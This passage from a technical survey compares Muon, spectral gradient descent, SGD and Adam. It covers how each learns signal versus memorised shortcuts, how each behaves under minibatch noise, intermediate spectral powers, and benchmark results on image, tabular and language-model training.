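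The shortcuts are either dispersed or collapsed. Dispersed shortcuts each have their own u and v, like one altered pixel anywhere in an image. Collapsed shortcuts have different u but the same v, like an altered pixel that is always in the same column. A weighted sum of n dispersed shortcuts typically has rank n, while a sum of collapsed ones always has rank one. The polar factor therefore treats the collapsed shortcuts as one direction and the dispersed ones as n directions.

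After long training, GD reaches the Frobenius margin solution. The spectral margin problem can have many solutions, so the theorem of Fan and colleagues does not identify the one SpecGD reaches. Braun and colleagues find it by tracking each example's share of the loss. SpecGD's weights approach the direction

a × (polar factor of S) + H

where H holds the memorised shortcuts and all its nonzero singular values are 1. H has one such value for collapsed shortcuts and n for dispersed ones.

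In their demonstration, n = 100, D = 100,000, λ = 125 and ρ = 0.45, and S has a single singular value of 1. If exactly 45 labels are wrong, the large-sample formulas give a signal weight a of 1 for collapsed shortcuts and only about 0.003 for dispersed ones. Comparing the signal's contribution to a new score with the typical noise gives these rough error rates:

| Shortcuts | GD, late | SpecGD, late | SpecGD, one step |
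|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 49% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Dispersed | Below 0.01% | 40% | Below 0.01% |

Braun and colleagues' simulations show the same reversal between the late-stage rules. GD was close to chance and SpecGD was nearly perfect when the shortcuts were collapsed, but GD did much better than SpecGD when they were dispersed.

GD fails on collapsed shortcuts because the memorised parts add up along the shared direction v, and every new input also has a component along v. SpecGD keeps that combined part no larger than the signal. With dispersed shortcuts, SpecGD enlarges 100 separate directions and gives each as much weight as it would give a useful one.

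The signal gets so little weight late in training because some labels are wrong. At first it grows as fast as any shortcut. But as it grows, the mislabelled examples become harder to fit and account for more of the loss, until their pull on the signal cancels that of the correctly labelled examples. The shortcuts keep growing after that. If the shortcuts are exactly perpendicular to one another, the signal disappears from the limiting direction. Otherwise, small random overlaps between them preserve a little of it.

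One SpecGD step from zero avoids this problem. It gives the signal and the shortcuts equal weight, and with these settings it fits all 100 labels, including the wrong ones. Further training cannot improve training accuracy, and in the dispersed case it ruins accuracy on new data.

The better rule also depends on the strength of the shortcuts. If S has Frobenius norm 1 and λ² is well above n, the late-stage results are:

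- With collapsed shortcuts, SpecGD has the lower error, until very strong shortcuts bring both rules close to chance.
- With dispersed shortcuts, GD has the lower error while λ² is well below D, and SpecGD has the lower error when λ² is well above D.

These results cover a linear classifier, full-batch gradients and exact SpecGD. They disprove any general claim that equalised steps overfit more than GD, or that they overfit less.

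### Models that see their data about once

Large language models usually train on most of their pretraining text about once. Each batch is new, so memorising one does little to reduce the loss on the next. Text is also partly unpredictable, which keeps the loss well above zero. The margin theorems and the late-stage overfitting results therefore do not apply directly to pretraining.

The order of learning and the spectral limit from weight decay don't depend on repeated data. The pairing network failed on combinations missing from its training data, and more samples of the same 14 pairings would not have included them. A large model could have the same problem if its training text leaves out some combinations of things it has learned separately.

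Ordinary validation loss might not reveal this, because the validation text comes from the same source as the training text. Muon does well by that measure. In the language-model test from their associative memory study, Li and colleagues trained a model of about 100 million parameters on up to 10 billion tokens, using the best of seven learning rates for each update rule. The reducible part of the validation loss fell faster with more data under Muon than under SGD.

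Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller and more specialised data set, is a harder test. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 million to 600 million parameters and ran about 29,000 fine-tuning experiments. Muon consistently had the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned the new task better for the same amount of forgetting. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest.

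Their explanation relies on a theorem about GD and exact SpecGD in a linear associative memory. It compares the two by the ratio of the right answer's average lead in score to the spread of the wrong answers' scores. After one step, this ratio is higher for GD than for SpecGD if there are enough facts per dimension, but GD's advantage levels off at about 18%. In the language models, the ratio was higher for Muon at small data budgets and for AdamW at large ones.

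Liu and colleagues also found that Muon produced a better pretrained GPT-2, but that this advantage can disappear after fine-tuning on mathematics. Based on an experiment with synthetic text, they suspect that rote memorisation is the cause. Fine-tuning with SGD did not solve the problem, because the model learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more of the pretraining text for the same improvement on those tasks.

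Neither fine-tuning study pretrained a model with SGD, so neither tests whether GD's order of learning would help a large model. Muon's loss of that order also probably doesn't explain why AdamW overtakes it, because Adam avoids GD's saddle points too, and in a simplified linear network the sign-based version of Adam learns all the components together, as SpecGD does.

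## Minibatch noise near the end of training

Most results so far on what each rule learns assume exact gradients. A minibatch gradient is the average gradient plus sampling noise, and near a minimum the average shrinks while the noise often does not. By the end of a run, the matrix used to compute the polar factor may be mostly noise.

### The average step

Without minibatch noise, fixed-size SpecGD bounces around the minimum because its steps never shrink. Noise makes the step directions partly random, so the average step shrinks with the gradient even though the individual steps stay the same size.

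For a single weight, the polar factor of the gradient is its sign. Suppose the average gradient is y and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If y = 0.1σ, the minibatch gradient has the right sign 54% of the time and the wrong sign 46% of the time, so the average step is 8% of the full length η. If y = 0.05σ, it is 4%. When y is small compared with σ, the average step is about −0.8ηy/σ, which is a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.8η/σ.

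Xie (2026), in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, proves the same for matrices. If every entry of the gradient has independent Gaussian noise of size σ, and the average gradient G is small compared with the noise, the average step is close to

−(ηc/σ)G

The constant c depends only on the shape of the matrix, and for a large square matrix of side N it is about 0.85/√N. In simulations with matrices of side 4 to 64, the measured rate was within 0.8% of this formula.

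The effective learning rate ηc/σ is inversely proportional to σ, the noise per entry. Making the batch four times as large halves σ and so doubles the rate. Momentum with μ = 0.95 also reduces the noise, which raises the rate by a factor of 6.2. For a 64 × 64 matrix with η = 0.02 and σ = 0.01, the effective rate is about 0.21 without momentum and 1.3 with it.

Since the average step is proportional to the gradient again, some of GD's order of learning returns. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show this for the two-layer linear network in which full-batch SpecGD learns all components together. They assume strong noise whose variance is proportional to the loss. The learned strength θ of a component with true strength s then follows, with time suitably rescaled,

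dθ/dt = √θ(s − θ)

From a start near zero, the learned size θ of a component of strength s is at first about s²t²/4 at time t, so a component of strength 4 is 16 times as large early on as one of strength 1. This ordering by strength is less pronounced than under GD, but it becomes more pronounced with more layers. In experiments on vision and language models, smaller batches also gave representations of lower effective rank. Momentum should weaken the effect, since it averages away much of the noise that causes it.

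### The random part that remains

Two rules can have the same average step and still differ in how much the individual steps vary. To isolate this difference, Xie gives SGD the learning rate ηc/σ, so that both rules approach the minimum at the same average speed.

For a single weight at the minimum, the SpecGD step is always η or −η, so its variance is η². The matched SGD step is about 0.8η times a standard Gaussian variable, so its variance is about 0.64η². SpecGD therefore has 57% more variance, because it takes a full step even when the noise is small and SGD would take a short one. This extra movement doesn't change the average step.

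The excess depends on how uneven the singular values of pure noise are, and is about 39% for large square matrices. A large N × N matrix of Gaussian noise has a nuclear rank of about 0.72N, and dividing the full rank N by this gives 1.39. The singular values of a 4 × 16 noise matrix are closer together, so the excess is only 9%. When the gradient contains no signal, equalising the singular values only amplifies the directions in which the noise happens to be small.

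### What momentum can and cannot remove

The weights change by the sum of many steps. With momentum, those steps are not independent, because successive momentum matrices share most of their gradients. Xie splits each Muon step into a part proportional to the momentum and a residual, which depends on the momentum through cubic and higher-order terms. The residual therefore changes faster than the proportional part as new gradients arrive.

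At μ = 0.95, the proportional part has a correlation of 0.95 with its value one step later and 0.60 with its value ten steps later. For the cubic part of the residual, the correlations are 0.86 and 0.21. The residual changes direction sooner, so more of it cancels when the steps are summed. Over a long window, the variance of the summed proportional part is 39 times what it would be if the steps were independent, compared with 13 times for the cubic part. The higher-order parts build up even less.

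For a 64 × 64 matrix, the excess variance falls from 39% for a single step to about 8% over a long window. It cannot reach zero because the residual's correlations are never negative, so over many steps the residual adds at least as much variance as independent steps would. Raising the momentum μ does not reduce the excess much, because the build-up of the cubic part relative to the proportional part levels off at one third as μ approaches 1. With the Newton–Schulz iteration and Nesterov momentum that Muon uses in practice, the excess for the same matrix falls from 51% to 7%.

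### From extra variance to a higher loss

If the noise stays constant and the learning rate is fixed, the loss on a quadratic problem ends up fluctuating around a floor above the minimum under both rules. Xie's theory, which simplifies how the residual responds to the changing weights, predicts that for small learning rates the ratio of the two floors equals the long-window variance ratio.

Simulations of the full rules support this. For 4 × 4 weight matrices, the floor under the polar rule was 46% above that of matched SGD when neither used momentum, and 8% above it with μ = 0.95. For 16 × 16 matrices with μ = 0.9, the gap stayed between 4% and 13% over a 320-fold range of learning rates. The simplified theory had predicted much larger gaps at the highest rates.

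The 8% gap between the two floors is small in practice. At small learning rates, each floor is proportional to the learning rate, so reducing Muon's learning rate by about 7% would lower its floor to SGD's, but Muon would approach that floor about 7% more slowly. The learning-rate decay in ordinary training runs lowers both floors by far more than this.

The theory suggests switching to SGD late in training. The switch would keep the momentum but stop taking its polar factor, and would set SGD's learning rate to ηc/σ, where σ is the noise in the momentum. Xie did not test this in a training run. Switching would require a reliable way to detect when noise dominates and to estimate the matching learning rate.

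Xie measured the excess variance on real gradients from a six-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare's text for 400 steps. He froze the weights and stored 8,192 minibatch gradients for six hidden matrices. He then fed random selections of these gradients to Muon and compared its summed updates over 256 steps with those of the matched linear rule. For the attention matrices, the excess was 42% to 45% without momentum, 19% with ordinary momentum of 0.95, and 13% to 14% with the Nesterov form.

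The excess with momentum is higher than the theory predicts for pure noise, mainly because the average gradient was still 1.0 to 1.7 times as large as the noise in the momentum. At step 100, the average gradient was 8 to 11 times as large as the noise, and the excess with heavy momentum was only 2% to 5%. Neither checkpoint is a good example of the noise-dominated stage, so the measurements confirm that the residual exists in a real network but provide little evidence about the benefit of switching.

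### Why momentum comes before the polar factor

An older method, Orthogonal-SGDM, applies momentum after computing the polar factor rather than before. *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares both orders with a version that has no momentum. Applying momentum first, as Muon does, gave the lowest validation loss throughout training on NanoGPT and on a 350-million-parameter LLaMA model.

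A diagonal matrix with independent noise on each diagonal entry shows the difference. Its polar factor contains only the signs of the entries. The table gives the average update at μ = 0.95 for three entries with different average gradients.

| Average gradient divided by noise | Polar factor first | Momentum first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

If the polar factor is computed before momentum is applied, each minibatch's noise can flip the sign of the middle entry, and averaging the signs leaves only a small update. If momentum is applied first, it averages out most of the noise before the sign is taken, and the middle entry moves as far as the strong one. The weakest entry stays below the noise in both cases, but it moves further when momentum is applied first.

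In a full matrix, noise also rotates the singular directions. Li and colleagues prove that heavier momentum widens the gap between the signal's singular values and those of the noise, which makes the leading singular directions more reliable. Their proof assumes that the signal keeps the same directions over time and does not average out. On frozen NanoGPT weights, heavier momentum shrank the small singular values more than the large ones. Li and colleagues also prove that for a weak rank-one signal in a very large matrix, momentum lets the polar factor keep some alignment with the signal, which it would otherwise lose almost entirely.

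They argue that once the polar factor has removed the difference in size between signal and noise, later momentum cannot recover it. This claim is too strong for the kind of noise in Xie's model, where averaging many polar factors does recover the direction of a small average gradient, as the second column of the table illustrates. However, applying the polar factor before momentum loses the equal treatment of strong and weak directions.

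### How large a batch Muon needs

The polar factor is most sensitive to noise when several singular values of the gradient are small. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, derive a formula for this. (An AI system wrote all but one section of the paper.) For a square gradient with nonzero singular values σᵢ, the sensitivity is

S = sum over all i ≠ j of 1/(σᵢ + σⱼ)²

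If all three singular values are 1, S is 1.5. If they are 1, 0.01 and 0.01, S is about 5,000, and nearly all of it comes from the two weak directions, which noise can easily rotate into each other. A single weak direction among strong ones raises S much less, because the sum of its singular value and any other is still large.

The paper defines a critical batch size at which the random part of the update is as large as the signal. This batch size is proportional to S, and momentum of 0.95 reduces it by a factor of 39. The formula is useful for comparing gradients, but it probably doesn't give a usable batch size, because it relies on a linear approximation for small noise and the noise is large at the critical batch size. The exact polar factor of a full-rank matrix has a fixed Frobenius norm, so its random part could be as large as the assumed signal only if its average were zero.

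Muon can remain in the noise-dominated regime even with a large batch. *High-dimensional isotropic scaling dynamics of Muon and SGD* (Wang, Paquette and Agarwala, 2025) studies linear regression with equal input variance in every direction. According to Braun and colleagues, this analysis shows that Muon with large batches effectively behaves like a linear method, which is why the phase retrieval study used inputs with unequal variance and a nonlinear network.

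The related model of Paquette and colleagues helps explain this. With an N × N weight matrix, the noise in a batch of size B is about N/√B times as large as the average gradient. For N = 1,000 and B = 10,000, the noise is ten times the gradient, even though the batch size is ten times N. When the noise is this large, Muon's average step is nearly proportional to the gradient, as in Xie's formula.

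In this model, with large batches, no momentum and the best learning-rate schedule, Muon is 1.13 times as fast as sign descent, while a single Newton–Schulz round, which is close to normalised SGD, is 1.57 times as fast. Muon therefore needs about 39% more steps than the single-round rule, the same 39% as above. At a constant learning rate η, Muon's fixed-size steps also keep the loss from falling below a floor proportional to η².

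When the input variances are uneven, Muon can correct for the unevenness, but small batches limit the correction to some directions. The limit depends on the effective batch size, which Paquette and colleagues define as B(1 + μ)/(1 − μ), or 39B at μ = 0.95. For variances that follow a power law, the limit disappears once the effective batch size is well above N. When the effective batch size is far below N and the variances fall faster than 1/i, the number of leading directions Muon corrects is roughly equal to the effective batch size. Without momentum, the remaining directions progress as they would under SGD.

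### When the noise itself is uneven

Xie's explicit constants assume equal noise in every direction. If the noise is uneven, Muon's average step is no longer a multiple of the gradient. For a matrix with many more columns than rows, the effective learning rate along each output direction is roughly inversely proportional to the noise in that direction. SGD uses the same learning rate in every direction, so it cannot reproduce this scaling.

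Tao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When and Why Muon Wins* that Muon can need far fewer steps than SGD when noise is uneven. They compare worst-case step counts on losses with limited curvature in the spectral norm. For a matrix whose smaller side is m, SGD needs on the order of m times as many steps as Muon when noise is negligible. When noise dominates, the factor ranges from m for evenly spread noise to m² for noise concentrated in a few directions. Adding momentum to SGD does not close the gap.

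The factor of m that appears even for evenly spread noise comes partly from measuring both rules in Muon's norms, so it need not contradict the isotropic results. Training counts as finished when the gradient's nuclear norm falls below a threshold, which can require its Frobenius norm to be √m times smaller than that threshold. If the curvature is also the same in every direction, its limit measured in the spectral norm is m times the sharpness. Using the sharpness instead in SGD's bound removes a factor of m, and the bounds for SGD and Muon then agree up to constants.

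Tao and colleagues found nearly even noise in the layers of a small image network, where Muon and SGD with momentum finished with almost the same performance. In language models, the noise was much more concentrated in the attention query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix, and Muon did far better than SGD. In a 1.34-billion-parameter model, Muon reached a validation loss of 3.22, while SGD reached only 6.22. That is very poor for a model of that size, so uneven noise may not be the only reason SGD did so badly.

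The comparison between Muon and SGD depends on the size of the average gradient relative to the noise left after momentum, which varies with batch size and training stage. Early in training, or with very large batches, more directions stand out from the noise, and Muon can equalise the steps along them. As gradients shrink, Muon's steps become proportional to the gradient again, starting in the weakest directions. Matched SGD then does slightly better if the noise is equal in all directions, but if it is uneven, Muon may keep an advantage until the end of training.

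## Intermediate rules between gradient descent and Muon in transformers

Muon's equal steps can amplify noise in weak directions, while GD hardly moves along them, so a rule between the two might do better than either. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such rules by raising every singular value of the update to a power p and keeping the singular directions. Setting p = 1 leaves the update unchanged and gives SGD with momentum, while p = 0 turns every singular value into 1 and gives Muon. The paper also tests the intermediate values p = 1/2 and p = 1/4.

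### Four powers in a GPT-2 model

The powers in between are harder to compute than the polar factor. Dong and Sawin (2026), in *Muon^p*, prove that no single polynomial, repeated as in Newton–Schulz, can produce them. Any value such an iteration converges to must be a fixed point of the polynomial. A polynomial other than the identity has only finitely many fixed points, but square roots take infinitely many values. Qi and colleagues instead iterate on two matrices, using each to correct the other in every round, which still needs only matrix multiplications.

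The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 200,000 steps, or about 98 billion tokens. Adam trained the vectors at a fixed learning rate in every run, and there was no weight decay. For the matrices, a coarse search found the right order of magnitude for each rule's learning rate, and about ten further runs refined it.

Each power acted either on the plain momentum or on Adam's update. The table gives the best validation losses.

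| Power p | What 100 and 1 become | Plain momentum | Adam's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 1 | 3.092 | 2.871 |
| 1/2 | 10 and 1 | 2.895 | 2.870 |
| 1/4 | 3.16 and 1 | 2.876 | 2.872 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2.887 | 2.879 |

With plain momentum, the square root alone gives 96% of the improvement from SGD to Muon, even though the two directions in the example still differ tenfold. With Adam's update, the choice of power hardly matters. Full equalisation didn't beat ordinary Adam, whether applied to momentum or to Adam's update, and Qi and colleagues conclude that Muon is not universally better than Adam.

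The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. As the learning rate rose from 0.0006 to 0.006, Adam's loss went from 2.884 to 2.889, then 2.871, then 2.882. The loss did not vary smoothly with the learning rate, so gaps of about 0.01 are weak evidence of which power is best. The gap of 0.2 between SGD and the others is much too large to attribute to chance.

Muon was the least sensitive to the learning rate. Its loss varied by only 0.004 between rates of 0.003 and 0.01, whereas the square-root rule did best at 0.2 and diverged at 0.3. Step length may explain part of this difference. If the gradient grows 100-fold, SGD's step grows 100-fold, the square-root step grows tenfold, and Muon's stays the same. The power therefore affects both how step length changes over time and how each step is divided among directions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

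An intermediate power may be more useful in fine-tuning, where Muon's pretraining advantage can disappear. Dong and Sawin fine-tuned models with billions of parameters and report that fractional powers improved validation loss and performance on downstream tasks.

### How sharp the strong directions have to be

All these rules set a step size αᵢ for each singular direction of the gradient. For example, the rule in *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) passes the singular values through an S-shaped function, so stronger directions still get larger steps but no step exceeds a cap.

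To find the best step sizes, we have to weigh the linear gain, σᵢαᵢ, against the curvature. If cᵢ is the curvature along direction i, and the directions do not interact, direction i lowers the loss by

σᵢαᵢ − ½cᵢαᵢ²

This is largest at αᵢ = σᵢ/cᵢ. The best power therefore depends on how quickly curvature grows with the size of the gradient. For a gradient with singular values 100 and 1:

| Curvatures | Best steps | Matching power |
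|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 100 and 1 | 1 (GD) |
| 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 (Muon) |
| 1,000 and 1 | 0.1 and 1 | −1/2 |

The earlier quadratic examples favoured the spectral step when the directions with large gradients were also sharp. Here, Muon's equal steps are ideal only when curvature grows in proportion to the gradient, so it is not enough for those directions to be sharper. If curvature grows faster than the gradient, Muon still moves too far along the directions with large gradients compared with those with small ones.

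### Measuring the best step in each direction

*Spectral Allocation* measures these best steps in transformers. The researchers took saved checkpoints of a 64-million-parameter language model and added a new minibatch gradient to the momentum, as Muon would. They split each of the 72 momentum matrices into its singular directions. One probe moved the weights along the strongest direction of all 72 matrices at once, another along the second strongest, and so on.

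For each probe, they measured the slope and curvature of the loss on a different batch and divided the slope by the curvature to get the best step. They repeated this on 20 such batches, with 32 probes per checkpoint. Exact searches along 773 directions gave similar results, with a median difference of about 5% over the range that matters for training.

The best step size was nearly the same for most directions but fell sharply near the strongest one. At training step 50, the second direction could take a step about twice as large as the first. This ratio rose to about 5 within a few hundred training steps and stayed there. The overall shape was the same in a 124-million-parameter model and when the model was trained with AdamW.

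This is good evidence that directions with large gradients are also sharp. During training, the strongest direction came to account for about 85% to 95% of the momentum's squared length and a similar share of the curvature summed over the separate directions. The flat part of the profile suggests that curvature is roughly proportional to the slope among the weaker directions, where Muon's equal steps are about right. Near the strongest directions, curvature grows faster than the slope.

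SGD nearly reverses the profile, putting 85% to 95% of its squared step length into the strongest direction, which tolerates the smallest step. Adam raises the weaker directions about tenfold relative to SGD, but the strongest still dominates. This comparison counts only the parts of Adam's update that match the momentum's singular directions. Muon takes the same step in every direction, which is close to the best step for the strongest direction and several times too small for most others.

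The paper describes the strongest direction as being at the edge of stability. On a quadratic loss, however, a step along one direction raises the loss only when it is more than twice the best length. The measurement therefore puts Muon's step in that direction near the best length, which is about half the limit.

### Rules built from the profile

The same researchers used the profile to design SAMuon. It keeps Muon's step size along the strongest direction and enlarges the steps along the others by a factor that rises over the first few dozen directions and then stays constant. A simpler version, SAMuon-lite, enlarges the steps equally along every direction except the strongest in each matrix. Both begin as Muon and phase in the change over the first 30% of training.

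They compared these rules with AdamW and with Scion, a variant of Muon, on web text. The models with 124 million and 300 million parameters saw 10 billion tokens, and the model with 1 billion saw 20 billion. These are the final validation losses with batches of 1,024 sequences:

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon (Scion) | SAMuon-lite | SAMuon | Tokens SAMuon saves over Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3.2105 | 3.1622 | 3.1438 | 3.1435 | 20.3% |
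| 300 million | 3.0297 | 2.9836 | 2.9663 | 2.9640 | 17.7% |
| 1 billion | 2.7599 | 2.7251 | 2.7117 | 2.7114 | 13.3% |

Across all seven combinations of model and batch size, SAMuon needed 13.3% to 24.0% fewer tokens than Muon to reach the same loss. Each result comes from a single run, but both new rules beat Muon in every combination. The savings were smaller in the larger models, though the researchers tuned the enlargement only on the smallest model and trained the larger ones on fewer tokens per parameter.

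SAMuon-lite gives the clearest evidence about what limits Muon's step length. At the best settings for the smallest model, its steps were about seven times as long as tuned Muon's in all but one direction per matrix. Muon did best at learning-rate factors of 50 or 71, even though the search went up to 141. One direction per matrix therefore seems to prevent Muon from taking much longer steps in the others. SAMuon's more detailed profile added at most 2.3 percentage points of token savings.

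### Curvature along whole updates

*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* measures one curvature for the entire update instead of one for each singular direction. In a 124-million-parameter model trained on web text, Muon and Adam took steps of similar Frobenius length, and the linear part of the loss decrease was also similar. But at equal validation loss, the curvature per unit of squared step length was on average 1.76 times as high along Adam's updates as along Muon's. The ratio was 2.94 at equal numbers of training steps, but Muon had reached a lower loss at those steps, so the first figure is the fairer comparison.

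Both parts of the loss decrease were measured on the batch that produced the update. This matters most for weak directions, which can fit one batch's noise without helping on another. When *Spectral Allocation* repeated its probes on the original batch, the best step size kept rising towards the weakest directions and varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Most of that rise disappeared on new batches. Muon's linear gain on new data may therefore be smaller than the measured gain, though its lower curvature could still give it the advantage.

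The paper also checks directly whether gradients lie in sharp directions. In a 9-million-parameter model trained with Muon on synthetic text, the researchers computed the full Hessian of individual attention matrices, each with 65,536 weights. They found 88 directions of clearly positive curvature, which held 87.1% of the gradient's squared length. The sharpest 30 held more than 80%. If the gradient were spread evenly over all the weights, 88 directions would hold about 0.1%. This result comes from one checkpoint of a small model, and it doesn't establish that curvature grows in proportion to each singular value.

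For GD, the paper has only a theorem and simulations on quadratic losses. In the simulations, the curvature along Muon's updates was 9% of that along GD's, and the curvature along Adam's was 50% of GD's. The simulated problems made curvature proportional to the square of the gradient, which by the formula above would favour a power of −1. This is a stronger link between gradient and curvature than Muon requires, so Muon's large advantage over GD in the simulations does not measure its advantage in a transformer.

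*How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?* (Deng, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares the structure of Muon's rescaling with that of the Hessian. It builds on earlier findings that a layer's Hessian is nearly block-diagonal, with one block for each output neuron. Muon multiplies the gradient G by (GGᵀ)^(−1/2), which keeps those blocks nearly separate when GGᵀ is nearly diagonal.

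The average of GGᵀ over random initial weights provably gets closer to diagonal as networks get wider. In a two-layer ReLU network, the ratio of diagonal to off-diagonal entries grows in proportion to the hidden width. Tests on untrained versions of Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Granite-4.0 showed the same trend with model width.

We can infer little from this result about whether the large gradient directions are sharp. The average of GGᵀ can be diagonal even when each gradient G has uneven singular values. For example, if G is a rank-one matrix with a random output direction, the average is a multiple of the identity, although each G has only one nonzero singular value. Two matrices can also share a block structure without having their large entries in the same blocks. Deng and colleagues explain why Muon's rescaling has a suitable form at initialisation, but the best steps in *Spectral Allocation*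 only became strongly uneven over the next few hundred training iterations.

### Allocation, curvature and stability

*Spectral Allocation* attributes Muon's speed to how it divides the step among directions, and rejects explanations based on the stability gained by limiting the spectral norm. The stability bound of Nguyen and colleagues uses the sharpest direction's curvature for every direction. If a rule makes the step seven times as long in all but one direction, the learning rate their bound guarantees falls at least about sevenfold. SAMuon-lite nevertheless trained well at a factor of 50, compared with 50 to 71 for Muon. A stability limit based on a single curvature therefore doesn't account for most of what matters here.

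The disagreement is much smaller if stability depends on the curvature in each direction. In that case, the strongest direction limits the learning rate, and a better allocation takes smaller steps in that direction and larger steps in the others. SAMuon's improvement is expected under both explanations, so it does not show that stability is unimportant.

The curvature and allocation explanations differ more clearly about very weak directions. Measurements on the original batch support enlarging the weakest directions most, whereas those on new batches support enlarging nearly all directions below the top by the same factor. Removing the weakest directions is not a good option either, as *Spectral Allocation* reports that Magakyan and colleagues found Muon performed markedly worse when they cut them from its update.

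In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) question whether precise step sizes matter. They extended the power family to negative powers, which give weaker directions larger steps than stronger ones, and rescaled the updates to keep their sizes comparable. The best powers for a GPT-2 model lay between 0 and −1 but varied considerably from batch to batch. In training runs, a power of about −1/3 closely matched Muon. Qi and colleagues had found a slight advantage at +1/4 without this rescaling, so the evidence does not favor any one exact power near zero.

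They then replaced the singular values with practically random numbers. Their rule, Kaon, repeatedly applies the map s → 4.1s(1 − s²)² to each singular value, which first enlarges small values and then makes them vary chaotically. Kaon closely matched Muon, including in NanoGPT runs with three random seeds.

This rules out the idea that every step needs a flat spectrum, but it is weaker evidence against the allocation explanation than it seems. Kaon still breaks the link between a large gradient and a large step. If a direction persists for many steps, its random factors should also largely average out, so the total movement would be much like Muon's. SAMuon's differences from Muon are consistent across steps, so they do not average out.

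Shumaylov and colleagues favour another explanation, that Muon succeeds because its step sizes stay close to optimal, whether or not equal singular values are ideal. They derive this from a random-features model, and its relevance to transformers is less certain.

They also set the largest singular values to zero and left the rest unchanged, to test whether a few oversized directions are SGD's only problem. This improved on SGD but did not match Muon. Uneven steps among the remaining directions could explain the gap, as the allocation explanation predicts. But the rule also discards any useful signal in the strongest directions, whereas SAMuon keeps those directions at Muon's scale. A fairer test would take a small, stable step in the strongest directions and leave SGD's steps in the others unchanged.

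## Full training runs: Muon against SGD and Adam

Muon became popular because of its results in full training runs, most of which compare it only with AdamW. Fewer runs include SGD, and those come largely from image classification, where SGD has long been a strong choice.

### Image classifiers

Muon's first well-known result was a speed record on CIFAR-10. In their 2024 post, Jordan and colleagues reported that Muon cut the time needed to reach 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. Jordan had set the earlier record with heavily tuned SGD, so the baseline was strong. The post recommends testing new optimisers in contests like this because beating a badly tuned baseline is not enough to set a record.

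Čović and colleagues adapted the record-setting script for a broader comparison. They tuned each rule separately, once with a constant learning rate and once with one that falls linearly, using 128 to 512 trials each time. They then trained 64 networks for 16 epochs in each case. The table gives the average validation accuracy.

| Rule | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muon with rescaled weights | 90% | 94% |
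| Muon with weight decay | 90% | 93% |
| Adam | 87% | 92% |
| SGD | 80% | 92% |

With a decaying learning rate, Muon leads SGD by only one or two points. The Muon version with the two-point lead also resets each weight matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm at every step, which the SGD and Adam runs did not do. SGD also ran without momentum, so some of Muon's lead may come from these differences rather than from how it treats singular values.

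A constant learning rate hurt SGD far more than Muon, even though Muon's fixed-size steps cannot settle into a minimum. SGD reached only 87% accuracy even on the training images, compared with 97% or 98% for Muon, so slow progress was probably a bigger problem than failing to settle.

The same runs give little support to the idea that Muon generalises better by finding flatter solutions. Čović and colleagues measured sharpness with a correction for the scale of the weights. By this measure, Muon's solutions were flatter than SGD's when the learning rate was constant but sharper when it decreased during training. With the decreasing rate, training accuracy exceeded validation accuracy by 6 or 7 percentage points under every update rule.

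*Muon Is Theoretically Wrong for Convolutions, but Empirically Effective* (Boissin, Massena et al., 2026) compares Muon to SGD with momentum on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Training | Muon accuracy | SGD accuracy | Muon time | SGD time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | 87.2% | 85.0% | 0.51 s | 0.50 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8 epochs | 94.0% | 91.3% | 3.07 s | 2.98 s |
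| ImageNet, 1 epoch | 54.1% | 30.5% | 15 min | 13 min |
| ImageNet, 30 epochs | 74.8% | 70.3% | 114 min | 94 min |

These margins probably overstate Muon's advantage. On ImageNet, Muon was tuned with a search over 48 settings, while the paper describes no search for SGD. On CIFAR-10, SGD reached 94% in the earlier speed record with a recipe designed for it, so its accuracy here may be only 91.3% because the training schedule suits Muon.

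On ImageNet, the gap shrank from 24 points to less than 5 as training got longer. Boissin and colleagues suggest that the network's capacity increasingly limits accuracy as training continues, and note that SGD remains highly competitive in schedules of several hundred epochs. The gap didn't narrow in their CIFAR-10 results, but it did in Tao and colleagues' 160-epoch run, where Muon was ahead until the learning rate dropped at epoch 80. SGD with momentum then quickly caught up, and both finished at about 91.5%.

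### Tabular data

The most even-handed test that includes SGD uses tables of numbers and categories, such as house sales or loan applications. *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 training methods on 17 data sets. Every method had the same number of tuning trials on each data set, usually 100, which also covered the size of the network. The researchers then retrained each method's best configuration ten times and measured it on separate test data.

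On plain MLPs, Muon was significantly better than AdamW on 12 data sets and significantly worse on two. Across five kinds of MLP-based network, it won 55 comparisons, tied 25 and lost 5. The improvements were small, averaging about 0.3% in relative score. On plain MLPs, AdamW gained twice as much from averaging the weights over recent steps.

Muon's average score was better than SGD's on 14 of the 17 data sets, equal on one and worse on two. Some differences were negligible, but others were sizeable, such as a 12% lower error for Muon on a data set of diamond prices. SGD did better than AdamW on five data sets, so the overall ranking of the three rules has many exceptions.

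### Language models with SGD as a contestant

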